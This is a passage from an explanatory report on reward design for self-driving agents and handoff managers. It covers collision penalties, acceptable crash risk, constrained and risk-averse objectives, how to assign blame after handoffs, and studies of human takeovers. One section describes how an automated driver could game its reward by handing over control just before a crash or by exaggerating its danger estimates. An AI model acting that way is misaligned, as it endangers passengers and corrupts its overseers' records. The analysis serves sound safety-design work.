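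The test trips were too short to expose this fault. The quickest safe trips took about 165 steps at the T-junction and 120 at the four-way junction.

Short trips have a different problem. Suppose one driver would certainly get through the T-junction in 175 steps, for a score of −75. The other would take 165 steps, for a score of −65, but has a chance $p$ of crashing at step 85, for a score of −185. The average score with the faster driver is

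$$-65(1-p) - 185p = -65 - 120p,$$

which is at least −75 as long as $p$ is no more than 10/120, or 8.3%. Under this reward, the manager should accept a crash on up to one trip in twelve to save one second.

If the penalty is $C$ instead of 100, the largest acceptable risk is $10/(C+20)$. For the manager to accept a risk of at most one in a million for that second, the penalty must be about 10 million, or 100,000 times the penalty in the study.

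Even one in a million is not especially strict. A manager that made one such trade every minute while driving at 50 km/h would cause an extra crash about every 830,000 km. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) cites an average of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for US drivers, so these trades alone would add about as many crashes as an average driver has in total.

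The manager that acts only at safety limits earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for running out of time without breaking a limit. Its total penalty is capped at 1, so a crash never scores below −1. If the only choices are a driver who will run out of time and one who will either reach the goal or crash, the manager should accept a crash risk of up to 50%. Because of the cap, raising the weight on collisions can't lower this threshold below 50%.

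In their 2023 grid model, Fuchs and colleagues charged 10 points for a move that hits a wall and 1 for an ordinary move, plus the driver's usage cost for each move. Hitting a wall doesn't end the trip, so with no usage costs it is worthwhile if it saves more than nine moves. Usage costs can make it worthwhile even when it saves far fewer. Suppose the car has to move two cells to the end of a corridor, and the usage costs are 7 for the one-cell driver and 1 for the three-cell driver. The one-cell driver needs two moves, which cost 16 points in total. The three-cell driver needs one move, which costs 11 points because it hits the wall and stops in the right cell.

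The researchers acknowledge that the manager can still allow a collision if that gives a higher total reward, and say they wanted to leave that option open. For safety-critical uses, they suggest a larger penalty, or ending the trip with a penalty when the car hits a wall. But ending the trip also removes the cost of the remaining moves. Suppose the penalty were 100, the model's existing charge for failing to reach the goal, and only the one-cell driver were available, at a usage cost of 7. Hitting a wall would then score better than finishing whenever more than 26 moves remained.

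### The smallest risk difference worth a handoff

The collision penalty also determines how much safer the other driver must be before a handoff is worthwhile. If the penalty is $c_x$ for a handoff and $C$ for a collision, the handoff must lower the chance of a collision by more than $c_x/C$. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* sets the penalty for driving into a car at 10. With a handoff penalty of 0.2, for example, the other driver must be more than two percentage points less likely to crash.

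The break-even rule then becomes

$$n(p_M - p_H) > q + \frac{c_x}{C}.$$

In the invented fog example, a takeover with 10 km of fog ahead prevents a net 15 crashes per million trips. A manager with a switching cost of 0.2 would choose that takeover only if the collision penalty were above about 13,300. With a penalty of 10, the manager would leave the automated driver in control through any realistic fog bank.

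In the lane-driving test by Balazadeh and colleagues, switching to the person for five steps and back carried a total penalty of 1.2, and the switch was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of hitting a car over those steps by at least 12 percentage points. Differences that large can occur on a grid where a fifth of the cells contain cars. With the same penalties, almost no handoff would be worthwhile on a real road, where crashes are thousands of times rarer.

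A threshold can be useful because it stops the manager from switching over trivial differences. But the designer should choose it deliberately, by deciding how many prevented crashes per million would justify an interruption, and then calculate the penalty from that number.

### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked how published reward functions weigh crashes against progress. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could compare the score of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the score of a car that stays parked. They assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crashing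 car higher.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout driving, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Original reward for the CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Sensing-failure manager, 2023 | −185 | −265 or lower | −65 |

*The first four rows follow Knox and colleagues' assumptions about speed and distance. The last row applies their test to the manager's reward at the T-junction.*

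In the roundabout task, the car could earn about 5 points every tenth of a second, and a collision deducted 10 points, about what it could earn in two tenths of a second. In the CARLA reward, as Knox and colleagues report it, the car earned 1 point per metre of progress, and completely wrecking it deducted 0.00002 points, equivalent to 0.02 mm of progress. In these tasks, a car that crashes mainly loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the trip. A car that stays parked misses the progress points for the whole trip, so it scores lower than one that crashes halfway.

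The sensing-failure manager's reward fails the test for a different reason. A parked car loses a point at every step until time runs out, then another 100 for not arriving. This had no effect in the study because the manager couldn't keep the car parked, but a designer who let the manager stop the car permanently would have to correct the reward first.

For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, this happens when

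$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

For the junction reward, $p$ is 83.5%, so a car that crashes on anything less than 16.5% of its trips should still drive. There are about five safe trips for each crash at this rate, and each is only 20 metres long, so the car could crash every 0.11 km. The crowd-driving reward has a much larger penalty, and its rate is one crash every 1.02 km. (The paper prints −515.71 as the score for a crash in this task, which leaves out part of the penalty. Its final result matches the corrected figure of −2,342.)

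Both rates are far worse than society accepts from human drivers. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. The most cautious of the nine rewards would still favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers. The researchers had to assume trip lengths for several papers, but no plausible change in those lengths would close a gap that large. One of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

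A low penalty doesn't always produce a dangerous driver. Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated drivers with 1 point for reaching a goal, −0.75 for each collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. Under this reward, hitting another car once and still arriving scores 0.25, which is better than not moving. Yet only 0.44% of the drivers collided in the average unseen test scene. Each scene came from a recording of real traffic in which people had reached the same goals within nine seconds, and the reward had no charge for time, so there was little to gain from taking risks. The exchange rate matters when safety and speed conflict, as they often do in fog. (Even this collision rate amounts to roughly one for every half hour of driving.)

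Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. Besides the comparison with a parked car and the acceptable crash rate, a designer should look for rewards that encourage a style of driving instead of measuring results. They found this in at least 13 of the 19 papers. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Designers should also look for loopholes, such as a car that drives in circles to keep collecting points for progress.

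The other four checks are warnings of possible problems. A reward may leave out something that matters, such as passenger comfort, or count the same harm twice, for example by penalizing both collisions and repairs. The designer may have adjusted the reward by trial and error until one program behaved well, although the same numbers may work badly elsewhere. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done this. A paper may also not describe its task fully, and only one of the ten papers gave a full description.

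### What a very large penalty does to learning

A designer could try to solve these problems with an enormous penalty, but a learning program would then have to learn from events it almost never experiences. The next table again uses the choice between the safe 175-step trip and the riskier 165-step trip.

| Collision penalty | Largest crash risk worth taking to save one second | Trips needed to measure the average score to within about 1 point |
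|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3% | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 100 million |

*The last column assumes that the faster trip has exactly the risk in the middle column. "Within about 1 point" means a standard error of 1.*

With a penalty of 10 million points and a true crash risk of one in a million per trip, the faster driver loses an average of 10 points per trip to crashes. This cancels the 10 points it gains by being faster, so the two drivers are equally good under this reward. However, a program that tries the faster driver 10,000 times has a 99% chance of recording no crash, and it will then estimate that this driver is 10 points better. If it records one crash, the average falls by 1,000 points and the same driver looks 990 points worse.

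Large penalties can also make a neural network's training unstable. Many programs learn by reducing the square of the difference between predicted and actual reward. An error of 10 million then counts a trillion times as much as an error of 10, so a single crash can overwrite what the network learned from ordinary driving. Programmers often prevent this by capping the size of rewards or errors, but capping rewards at 100 would reduce a penalty of 10 million to 100.

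A large penalty can also make the program too cautious to learn. Suppose arriving is worth 100 points, staying parked is worth 0, and an untrained program crashes on half of its trips. With any penalty above 100, the program should stay parked, so it learns nothing about driving. Once it crashes on only 1% of trips, it should keep driving with a penalty of up to 9,900. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the program improves, until it reaches the value the designer wants. If the penalty stopped rising before then, the manager would learn to give collisions too little weight. They also suggest beginning with a program that can already drive reasonably well.

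A large penalty can have little effect if the program discounts later rewards heavily. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined, one used a discount of 0.9 for each tenth of a second, so a crash five seconds ahead counted for only 0.5% of its full penalty. A discount of 0.99, the most common choice, would raise this to about 60%. Discounting especially affects managers, which have to request a takeover several seconds before the danger.

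In *BXRL* (2026), a program learning to drive on a simulated highway first avoided collisions by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane. Its survival measure rose from 0.04 to 0.37 over the first million steps. Later it began to collide more often, because the points it gained from extra speed outweighed the points it lost in crashes.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tests different collision penalties on a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles. With a penalty of 1, two training runs left a gap of only 5.5 mm. Raising the penalty from its default value to 10 cut collisions from 6.5% to 1.0% and gave an average gap of 17.3 mm, but only two of ten runs still succeeded more than half the time with the largest obstacles. When the reward also included a term based on an artificial potential field, a standard way of steering robots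 away from obstacles, all 30 runs did. Raising the penalty therefore helped the robot learn to keep its distance, but less dependably than adding this term.

Two other studies suggest that the penalty may matter less when a program has other sources of information about danger. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a driving model that first learned by imitation and then practised with penalties. Adding a collision penalty raised its success rate by 1.4% and barely changed its overall driving score, while a penalty for ignoring stop signs helped considerably more. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the collision penalty entirely and relied on a reward based on a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. Their system had the lowest rate of extreme collisions among those tested without the penalty, although others matched or beat it at completing routes.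 None of these four experiments included a handoff, so they don't show how the penalty affects a manager's choice of driver.

### Limits on risk and measures of the worst outcomes

Instead of choosing a penalty, a designer can set a limit on the probability of a crash and have the program find the penalty. Researchers call this a *constrained* Markov decision process. If $J$ is the average reward from everything except crashes, $P$ is the probability of a crash and $d$ is the limit, the program maximises

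$$J - \lambda P,$$

and after each batch of trips adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(P - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. The multiplier is a collision penalty that rises when there are too many crashes and falls when there are fewer than the limit allows.

For example, suppose the faster driver saves 10 points on every trip but crashes on 2% of them, the slower driver never crashes, and the limit is 0.5%. The program always chooses the faster driver when the multiplier is below 500, which breaks the limit, so the multiplier rises. It always chooses the slower driver when the multiplier is above 500, so the multiplier falls. The best policy within the limit is to use the faster driver on a quarter of trips, chosen at random. It is odd to expose passengers to different risks at random, but the limit allows it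 because it applies only to the average crash rate.

A limit is easier to justify in public than a penalty of 10 million points, but it doesn't reward the program for doing better than the limit. When collisions are well below a 0.5% limit, the multiplier can fall to zero, and crashes then carry no penalty until the limit is reached. A limit on the average across a fleet also lets the manager concentrate the risk on a few people, such as those who travel in fog, unless the designer sets a separate limit for each situation. If no available choice meets the limit, the multiplier keeps rising and causes the same problems as any other enormous penalty.

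The program also has to measure $P$. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about 3 million trips without a crash, by the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for traffic deaths.

Another approach is to judge each policy by its worst outcomes. *Conditional value at risk* is the average result over the worst share $\alpha$ of trips, such as the worst 5%. This is risk aversion in the financial sense. In the T-junction example, if the chance of a crash is no more than $\alpha$, the faster driver's score becomes

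$$-65 - \frac{120p}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the largest acceptable risk falls from 8.3% to 0.42%. Considering only the worst 5% of trips has the same effect here as making the difference between a crash and a safe trip twenty times larger. To lower the acceptable risk to one in a million without changing the penalty, the designer would have to judge the policy by its worst 12 trips in every million, and data would again be too scarce.

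This method also can't repair a reward that ranks outcomes wrongly. With 300 steps to go, the sensing-failure manager would score −100 for an immediate crash and −200 for a safe arrival. The safe trips would therefore count as the worst ones, and a manager that concentrated on the worst trips would have an even stronger incentive to crash.

### Making the penalty depend on the harm

A fixed penalty treats a scraped bumper and a fatal crash as equally bad. It also gives a driver no reason to brake when a collision is certain, and with a charge for every step, braking lowers the score because it delays the impact. The crowd-driving reward in Knox and colleagues' review avoids this with a penalty of

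$$1000\,(v^2 + 0.5),$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. Slowing from 20 to 10 m/s before the impact reduces the penalty from 400,500 to 100,500. For a manager, this means there is still a better and a worse choice of driver when neither can avoid the crash.

The car's own speed is an incomplete measure of harm. If a manager stops the car in a foggy motorway lane and a lorry hits it at 30 m/s, the penalty is only 500 because the car wasn't moving. The vehicles' relative speed would be a better measure here, and the penalty should also depend on whether the car hits a person or a traffic cone.

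Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that crashes, delays and repairs share a unit. US government agencies already put a monetary value on reducing small risks of death. In 2020, the Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million for each death prevented. Suppose, using made-up values, that a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour and an ordinary crash costs $20,000. Saving one second is then worth about half a cent, which would justify a 1 in 3.6 million risk of an ordinary crash or a 1 in 2.1 billion risk of a death. If the penalty for each tenth of a second is 1 point, the matching penalties are 36 million points for an ordinary crash and 21 billion for a death.

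These figures depend on contestable values, and Knox and colleagues present the idea as preliminary. But people can argue about the cost of a crash in dollars more easily than about whether the penalty should be 100 points or 1,000. Using dollars doesn't make rare crashes easier to learn from, so a designer would still need estimates of crash risk from other data. The manager could then weigh the probability of a crash without having to experience one.

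### Who pays for a crash just after a handoff

Even a penalty of the right size can train the automated driver to behave badly if the wrong driver receives it. Suppose the automated driver detects a stopped lorry too late and has a 50% chance of hitting it. If it hands over now, the person will have about a second to react and an 80% chance of hitting the lorry. The penalty is 100 points for a collision and 1 point for a handoff. If the designer penalises only the driver in control at impact, the automated driver improves its average score from −50 to −1 by handing over, even though this makes a collision more likely.

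| Rule for the collision penalty | Automated driver keeps control | Automated driver hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Charge whoever is driving at impact | −50 | −1 |
| The same, with a handoff cost of 10 | −50 | −10 |
| Charge the previous driver too if the crash comes within 10 seconds | −50 | −81 |
| Charge the team, whoever is driving | −50 | −81 |
| Charge only for the risk that the handoff adds | 0 | −31 |

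*Average scores for the automated driver, or for a manager judged by the automated driver's record.*

The same fault appears if the automated driver's training episode ends at the handoff, because a crash after the handoff is not scored. A manager has the same incentive if its designer counts only crashes under automated control.

Raising the switching cost is a poor remedy. It would have to exceed 50 points to remove the incentive in this example, and the manager would then hand off control only if doing so lowered the risk of a collision by at least 50 percentage points.

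Charging the previous driver for a limited time works better, but the length of that time matters. With a limit of 10 seconds, the automated driver can avoid the penalty by handing over 11 seconds before a crash. That is harmless if the person has had time to take over properly, but not if they are asleep. A designer might instead reduce the automated driver's share of the penalty gradually. If the share is $w$, and the crash risks are $p_M$ with the automated driver and $p_H$ with the person, handing over brings no advantage, even before the handoff cost, as long as

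$$w\,p_H \ge p_M.$$

In the example, the automated driver must carry at least 62.5% of the penalty. If its share falls steadily from 100% to zero over 10 seconds, it drops below 62.5% after 3.75 seconds, when many people would still be working out what is happening on the road. The automated driver should therefore carry the full penalty for at least as long as a slow person needs to recover.

If the penalty for a collision falls on the whole team, the manager cannot avoid it by changing drivers before the impact, however early it does so. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* uses a shared penalty of this kind, and the sensing-failure manager's single reward has the same effect. The drawback is that a shared penalty gives little information about whose mistake caused the crash. If the automated driver is also learning, it will sometimes be penalized for a human error it could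 not have prevented, and it will need more trips to distinguish those errors from its own.

Penalizing the manager for added risk gives it more precise feedback. In the example, the handoff raises the risk of a crash by 30 percentage points, so the manager loses 30 points, plus 1 for the handoff itself. A handoff that lowered the risk would earn points. But someone has to estimate what would have happened without the handoff, and an automated driver that supplied its own estimate could gain by exaggerating the danger it was in.

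Developers can face similar incentives. Knox and colleagues describe California's requirement that companies report both collisions and *disengagements*, when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Safety drivers who intervene early prevent some collisions but add disengagements, so a company can lower either number by letting the other rise. Knox and colleagues recommend considering the two together. For a car that switches between human and automated driving, the collision count should also include crashes shortly after a handoff. Otherwise, a system could improve its record by giving up control just before a crash.

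## When the driver overrules the car and when the car overrules the driver

A separate program that chooses whether the human or the software should drive is still mostly a research idea. In ordinary cars, one of those two usually makes the choice, as when the person presses a pedal because they don't like what the software is doing, or the software brakes because the person hasn't.

### Why people intervene

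In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers why they intervened. For a week, 17 Porsche employees commuted in cars with a Level 1 system, which controls speed while the person steers, and recorded a spoken explanation after each intervention. They intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, about once every 1.7 minutes.

| Reason for intervening | Share |
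|---|---|
| The driver preferred a different speed or timing | 53.7% |
| The system wasn't designed for the situation, such as a red light | 27.7% |
| The system had wrong sensor or map data | 12.3% |
| Unintentional, unknown or other | 6.0% |

*Each driver counts equally. Many interventions were small changes to the set speed, not full takeovers.*

More than half of the drivers' interventions were optional. The most common kind was a change of speed on a straight road, and about 85% of those changes took the car above the speed limit. In roughly a fifth of all interventions, the driver overruled the car in order to speed.

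Others were clearly useful. About once an hour, a driver corrected the system because it had failed to detect a vehicle ahead.

The figures come from drivers who already knew the system and the route, and most of the driving was outside towns and off motorways. The mix would probably be different in a Level 2 car on a motorway, where there are fewer bends and junctions at which the driver and the system could conflict.

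A driver who trusts the car too little may take over needlessly, and one who trusts it too much may wait too long. The commuter study measured satisfaction, not trust. Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied, with a rank correlation of −0.60, but a person can dislike how slowly a car enters a roundabout and still trust it to brake. In the tailgating experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, people rated their trust after the drive, so the ratings can't show whether trust made anyone slower to take over.

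### Whether people intervene in time

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. About two-thirds involved carmakers' own assistance systems, and the rest involved openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Their main analysis covers 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane and the driver was not about to turn, change lanes or stop at a traffic light.

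In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the software disengaged. Wang and Zhou calculated the *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. In cases where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the software disengaged.

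This doesn't mean that 78.5% of the drivers acted too late. With a gap $s$, a closing speed $c$ and relative braking $b$, the time to collision changes at a rate of

$$-1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}.$$

Suppose the gap is 30 m, the closing speed is 10 m/s and the driver brakes at 2.5 m/s². The time to collision falls from 3 seconds to 2.8 before it rises again, and the cars end up 10 m apart. The driver had plenty of room, yet this takeover would count among the 78.5%.

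Some takeovers left very little time to avoid a collision. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, and in 43% of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. After the takeover, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40% of those approaches. But the researchers selected these cases because they were dangerous, so these figures don't show how often takeovers in general come too late.

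Drivers in the recordings also seemed more likely to take over when the car braked later than they would have. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to the seconds after takeovers, then used it to simulate what a person would have done in the second before. They compared the car with the simulated driver using *looming*, the closing speed divided by the gap. For every 0.01 per second by which the car's looming exceeded the simulated driver's, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. For example, if the car is 50 m from a lorry and closing at 10 m/s when a person would have slowed to closing at 9 m/s, the excess is about 0.02 per second and the odds are about 44% higher. But the measure improved predictions only slightly, raising a standard accuracy score from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

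### Turning interventions into training data

Each intervention is evidence of what the person wanted at that moment, and an automated driver can learn from it. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, applied this idea to a speed-control system like the one in the commuter study. After each drive, their program averages the speed the car had planned with the speed the driver chose. It also starts the speed change up to 3 seconds earlier, because people react late.

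If the car planned to take a bend at 50 km/h and the driver pushed it to 60, it will plan for 55 on the next drive. If the driver pushes it to 60 again, it will plan for 57.5. In a driving simulator, 43 people were more satisfied with this system than with one that didn't adapt, and they intervened less often.

Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean safer driving. In the commuter study, most of the drivers' changes to the set speed on straight roads took the car above the limit. Because the program copies such changes directly instead of averaging them, a car that learned from these drivers would learn to speed.

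### Charging the car for provoking an intervention

An automated driver that learns from human interventions can come to depend on them. If a person always steers it back onto the road, the trips in its training data go well even when its own choices are bad. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) addressed this by penalizing the automated driver for each intervention it causes. Real people intervened in the experiments, but the roads and traffic were simulated.

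The method works as follows.

1. **Act.** At each step, the automated driver chooses a steering value and a throttle value between −1 and 1. Negative steering means left, and negative throttle means braking.

2. **Intervene.** A person watches and takes over when they think the car is doing something wrong.

3. **Correct.** The program compares the person's action with that of a simple rule-based driver, estimates which will turn out better and carries out that one. This is the corrected action.

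4. **Charge.** At the first step of the intervention, the automated driver pays a cost based on the angle between its own action, $a_{\text{car}}$, and the corrected one, $a_{\text{cor}}$:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{car}} \cdot a_{\text{cor}}}{\lVert a_{\text{car}}\rVert \, \lVert a_{\text{cor}}\rVert}.$$

5. **Look ahead.** The program learns to predict the total of these costs over the rest of the trip, counting later ones for less. It then favours actions with a low predicted total.

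The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposites.

| Automated driver's action (steering, throttle) | Corrected action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate straight ahead (0, 0.5) | Accelerate and steer left (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.29 |
| Accelerate straight ahead (0, 0.5) | Brake and steer left (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.71 |
| Accelerate straight ahead (0, 0.5) | Brake fully (0, −1) | 2 |
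| Brake gently (0, −0.1) | Brake fully (0, −1) | 0 |

*Invented actions, with costs from the formula.*

The program penalizes only the first step of an intervention because the automated driver's action at that moment prompted the person to take over. If it penalized every step, the total would also depend on how long the person chose to keep driving. Looking ahead matters because the mistake often comes before the intervention. A car that enters a bend too fast may prompt an intervention two seconds later, so the predicted penalty favors slowing down before the bend.

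As the last row of the table shows, the angle doesn't depend on how strong an action is, so a car that brakes far too gently isn't penalized when the person brakes fully. The method partly makes up for this weakness with a separate training signal, which raises the estimated value of each of the person's corrections relative to the automated driver's own choice.

More seriously, the program treats a lack of intervention as approval. If the person is tired and fails to notice a dangerous gap, the automated driver receives no penalty and learns that the gap was acceptable.

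Huang and colleagues trained their system in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road layouts, and tested it without human help on 50 layouts not used in training.

| Driver | Trips completed | Collision cost per trip | Total collision cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 31% | 0.49 | None |
| Reinforcement learning without people | 65% | 0.52 | 1,130 |
| Earlier method with interventions | 82% | 1.45 | 37 |
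| Huang and colleagues' method | 85% | 0.47 | 17 |
| Person | 100% | 0.03 | None |

*The collision cost is 1 for every time step in a collision. The person's figures come from the training roads. The second row is the most successful of several such programs.*

The clearest benefit was in training. The new method needed 30,000 steps, about a quarter of them under human control, while the program without human help needed a million and had nearly 70 times the collision cost. On the test roads, the new system completed far more trips than the simple rules did, but its collision cost per trip was about the same as theirs and roughly 16 times the person's.

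Penalising interventions seems to matter a lot. Without the part of the method that minimises them, the system completed only 32% of trips, and its collision cost rose to 3.67. Without the angle-based cost, it completed 46%. Huang and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

### Interventions on a schedule

Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, also used real people and a simulated road, but the program gave people the steering wheel on a fixed schedule, once every 20,000 steps, up to five times. The timing of a correction therefore doesn't indicate danger, but a tired person's failure to intervene also can't be misread as approval.

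Their system uses two neural networks to estimate the value of each steering angle, and takes the lower estimate to avoid overconfidence. During an intervention, it combines the estimate for the person's action, $Q_H$, with the estimate for the action it would have chosen itself, $Q_M$:

$$Q = \lambda Q_H + (1-\lambda) Q_M.$$

It then adjusts the networks so that $Q$ comes closer to the reward that actually followed. (As printed, the method sets $Q_H$ to 0 when nobody intervenes, which would distort the estimates for ordinary driving. Presumably the program applies the weights only during interventions.)

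| Weight on the person's action, $\lambda$ | Average reward, training road | Average reward, new road |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1 to 0 during training | 859 | 235 |
| 1 throughout | 812 | 157 |
| 0.5 throughout | 695 | 82 |
| 0 (no human input) | 762 | 78 |

The equal weighting did worst on the training road. Sygkounas and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the person's choices and the program's. Their explanation makes sense because only the person's action moved the car, yet the formula assigns half the credit for the result to a steering angle the car never used.

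Starting with a high weight and lowering it worked best, but the car still did poorly on the new road. A trip ended when the car earned 1,000 points or crashed, so with an average of 235 points it must have crashed on most trips. The researchers also did only two training runs for each version that used human input, so the differences between the weights are less certain.

The researchers then tried to work out whether each intervention had been necessary. They trained a separate model to predict what would have happened if the automated driver had kept control for the next four steps, an outcome that ordinary crash records lack. The model's predictions supported the human intervention 94.2% of the time. In their example, the person's actions earned 2.22 points, and the model predicted 2.04 for the automated driver. That difference of 0.18 could be due to model error, which averages 0.06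 per step and could add up to 0.24 over four steps. Four steps may also be too few for the benefit of a good intervention to appear.

### When the car brakes, steers or stops

With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the software decides whether a collision is close enough to justify braking without the driver's permission. To avoid an obstacle at distance $s$ with closing speed $c$, the car has to brake at $c^2/2s$ or harder. If it can brake at 8 m/s² and is closing at 20 m/s (72 km/h), it must start at least 25 m away, which is 1.25 seconds before it would hit the obstacle at that speed.

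At that moment, the driver may still be planning to swerve. Moving 2 m sideways with an acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, so the driver has another third of a second before they must start swerving. If the software brakes at 25 m, it prevents the crash but will sometimes overrule someone who was about to drive around the obstacle. If it waits until swerving is impossible too, the car hits the obstacle at about 38 km/h. Under these assumptions, the conflict disappears at closing speeds below about 50 km/h, because the car can still brake in time after it is too late to swerve.

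False activations are also dangerous because someone may be following closely. Let $p$ be the chance that a crash is really coming and $r$ the chance that needless braking causes a crash from behind. If braking always prevents the first crash, it lowers the total risk when

$$p > (1-p)\,r.$$

If $r$ is 1%, the car should brake whenever $p$ is above about 1%. But at that threshold, 99 of every 100 activations would be needless, and many drivers would switch the system off. A designer may therefore have to set the threshold higher than the crash risks alone would justify.

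The software can also add braking force after a person presses the pedal. Wang and Zhou suggest that cars should keep assessing whether this help is needed after the driver takes over from the automated system, because the danger often keeps growing while the driver's braking builds up.

Lane intervention depends more on guessing what the driver intends. A car that is 0.3 m from the lane marking and drifting towards it at 0.5 m/s will cross it in 0.6 seconds. The driver could be sleepy or could be making room for a cyclist. An indicator or a firm turn of the wheel suggests that the driver means to cross, so the software can hold back when it detects either. However, drivers often don't indicate before swerving to avoid something.

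Stopping for an unresponsive driver causes less conflict between driver and car. When the automated system is driving and the person doesn't respond to a takeover request, UN rules require a minimal risk manoeuvre. When the person is driving, there may be no such request, so the software has to infer the problem from signs such as closed eyes or a lack of steering. It can first sound an alarm and begin to slow the car. A driver who is awake can then cancel the stop by steering or pressing a pedal. A driver who has fainted gives no instruction for the car to overrule. The main danger comes from stopping, especially in a motorway lane.

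### How automatic steering changed who gave way

Even an intervention that prevents collisions can change how people drive before it takes effect. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested this with small robot cars on a real track. They recruited 300 people online and put them in pairs to play ten rounds. In each round, the two people remotely drove their cars towards each other along a single-lane road, and each earned up to $1.50 for reaching the far end quickly. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%.

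Some cars only gave a warning. Others automatically stopped once when within a set distance of an obstacle, swerved off the road at the last moment, or did both. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Rounds in which pairs took turns giving way, without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 5.3% | 24.7% |
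| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which just one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%. The pause gave drivers time to work out what the other would do. Automatic steering reduced this share to 4.7%. Collisions happened in 10.7% of rounds with only a warning. Automatic steering made them less frequent, but automatic braking had no clear effect on them.

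The payoffs explain why people stopped giving way. Suppose a driver earns 10 points for going straight, loses 4 of them by swerving, and earns nothing in a collision. If the other driver is going straight, swerving is the better choice because it earns 6. But suppose the car swerves automatically when both drivers go straight, which takes 3 points from each. Going straight then earns 7 if the other driver also goes straight and 10 if they give way, while swerving earns 6 either way. Each driver therefore does better by going straight, whatever the other does. If both always go straight, each earns 14 points over two rounds, although each would earn 16 by taking turns.

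In the experiment, people with automatic steering earned more than those in any other group, including pairs who took turns. They drove faster and reached the end 2.5 seconds sooner than people without assistance. Automatic steering made them no less safe, but it removed the habit of cooperating. People were more satisfied with the other driver when that driver gave way, regardless of how much they earned.

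The results also show directly how much drivers relied on the machine. Without messages, 30% of drivers with only a warning gave way before the warning came, compared with 3% of those with automatic steering. In 88% of cases, people with automatic steering left the swerve to the car. They knew that the car would swerve and had little reason to act first, so they weren't necessarily being careless.

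In a further test with 60 people, half of the pairs lost automatic steering after five rounds. They didn't give way significantly more often in the remaining five. The result comes from only 15 pairs, and participants met the same stranger ten times on a toy road, whereas drivers in ordinary traffic rarely meet again and a car with automatic steering will often face one without it.

### Who should have the last word

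UN rules for automated lane-keeping let the driver override the system at any time, for good reasons. The software may be wrong about what is in front of the car. In about 30% of the rapid approaches that Wang and Zhou reviewed, a vehicle visible on video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared late or didn't match the video. A car that could block the driver's braking might do so because of the same error that made braking necessary. Simple rules can also fail in situations that people find easy. The rule-based driving system in the study by Huang and colleagues often got stuck behind traffic cones and broken-down vehicles.

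Responsibility is another reason to let the driver overrule the car. A driver who is legally responsible for a crash needs the power to prevent it. A carmaker that lets the software block a driver's instruction would have to accept responsibility for blocking it.

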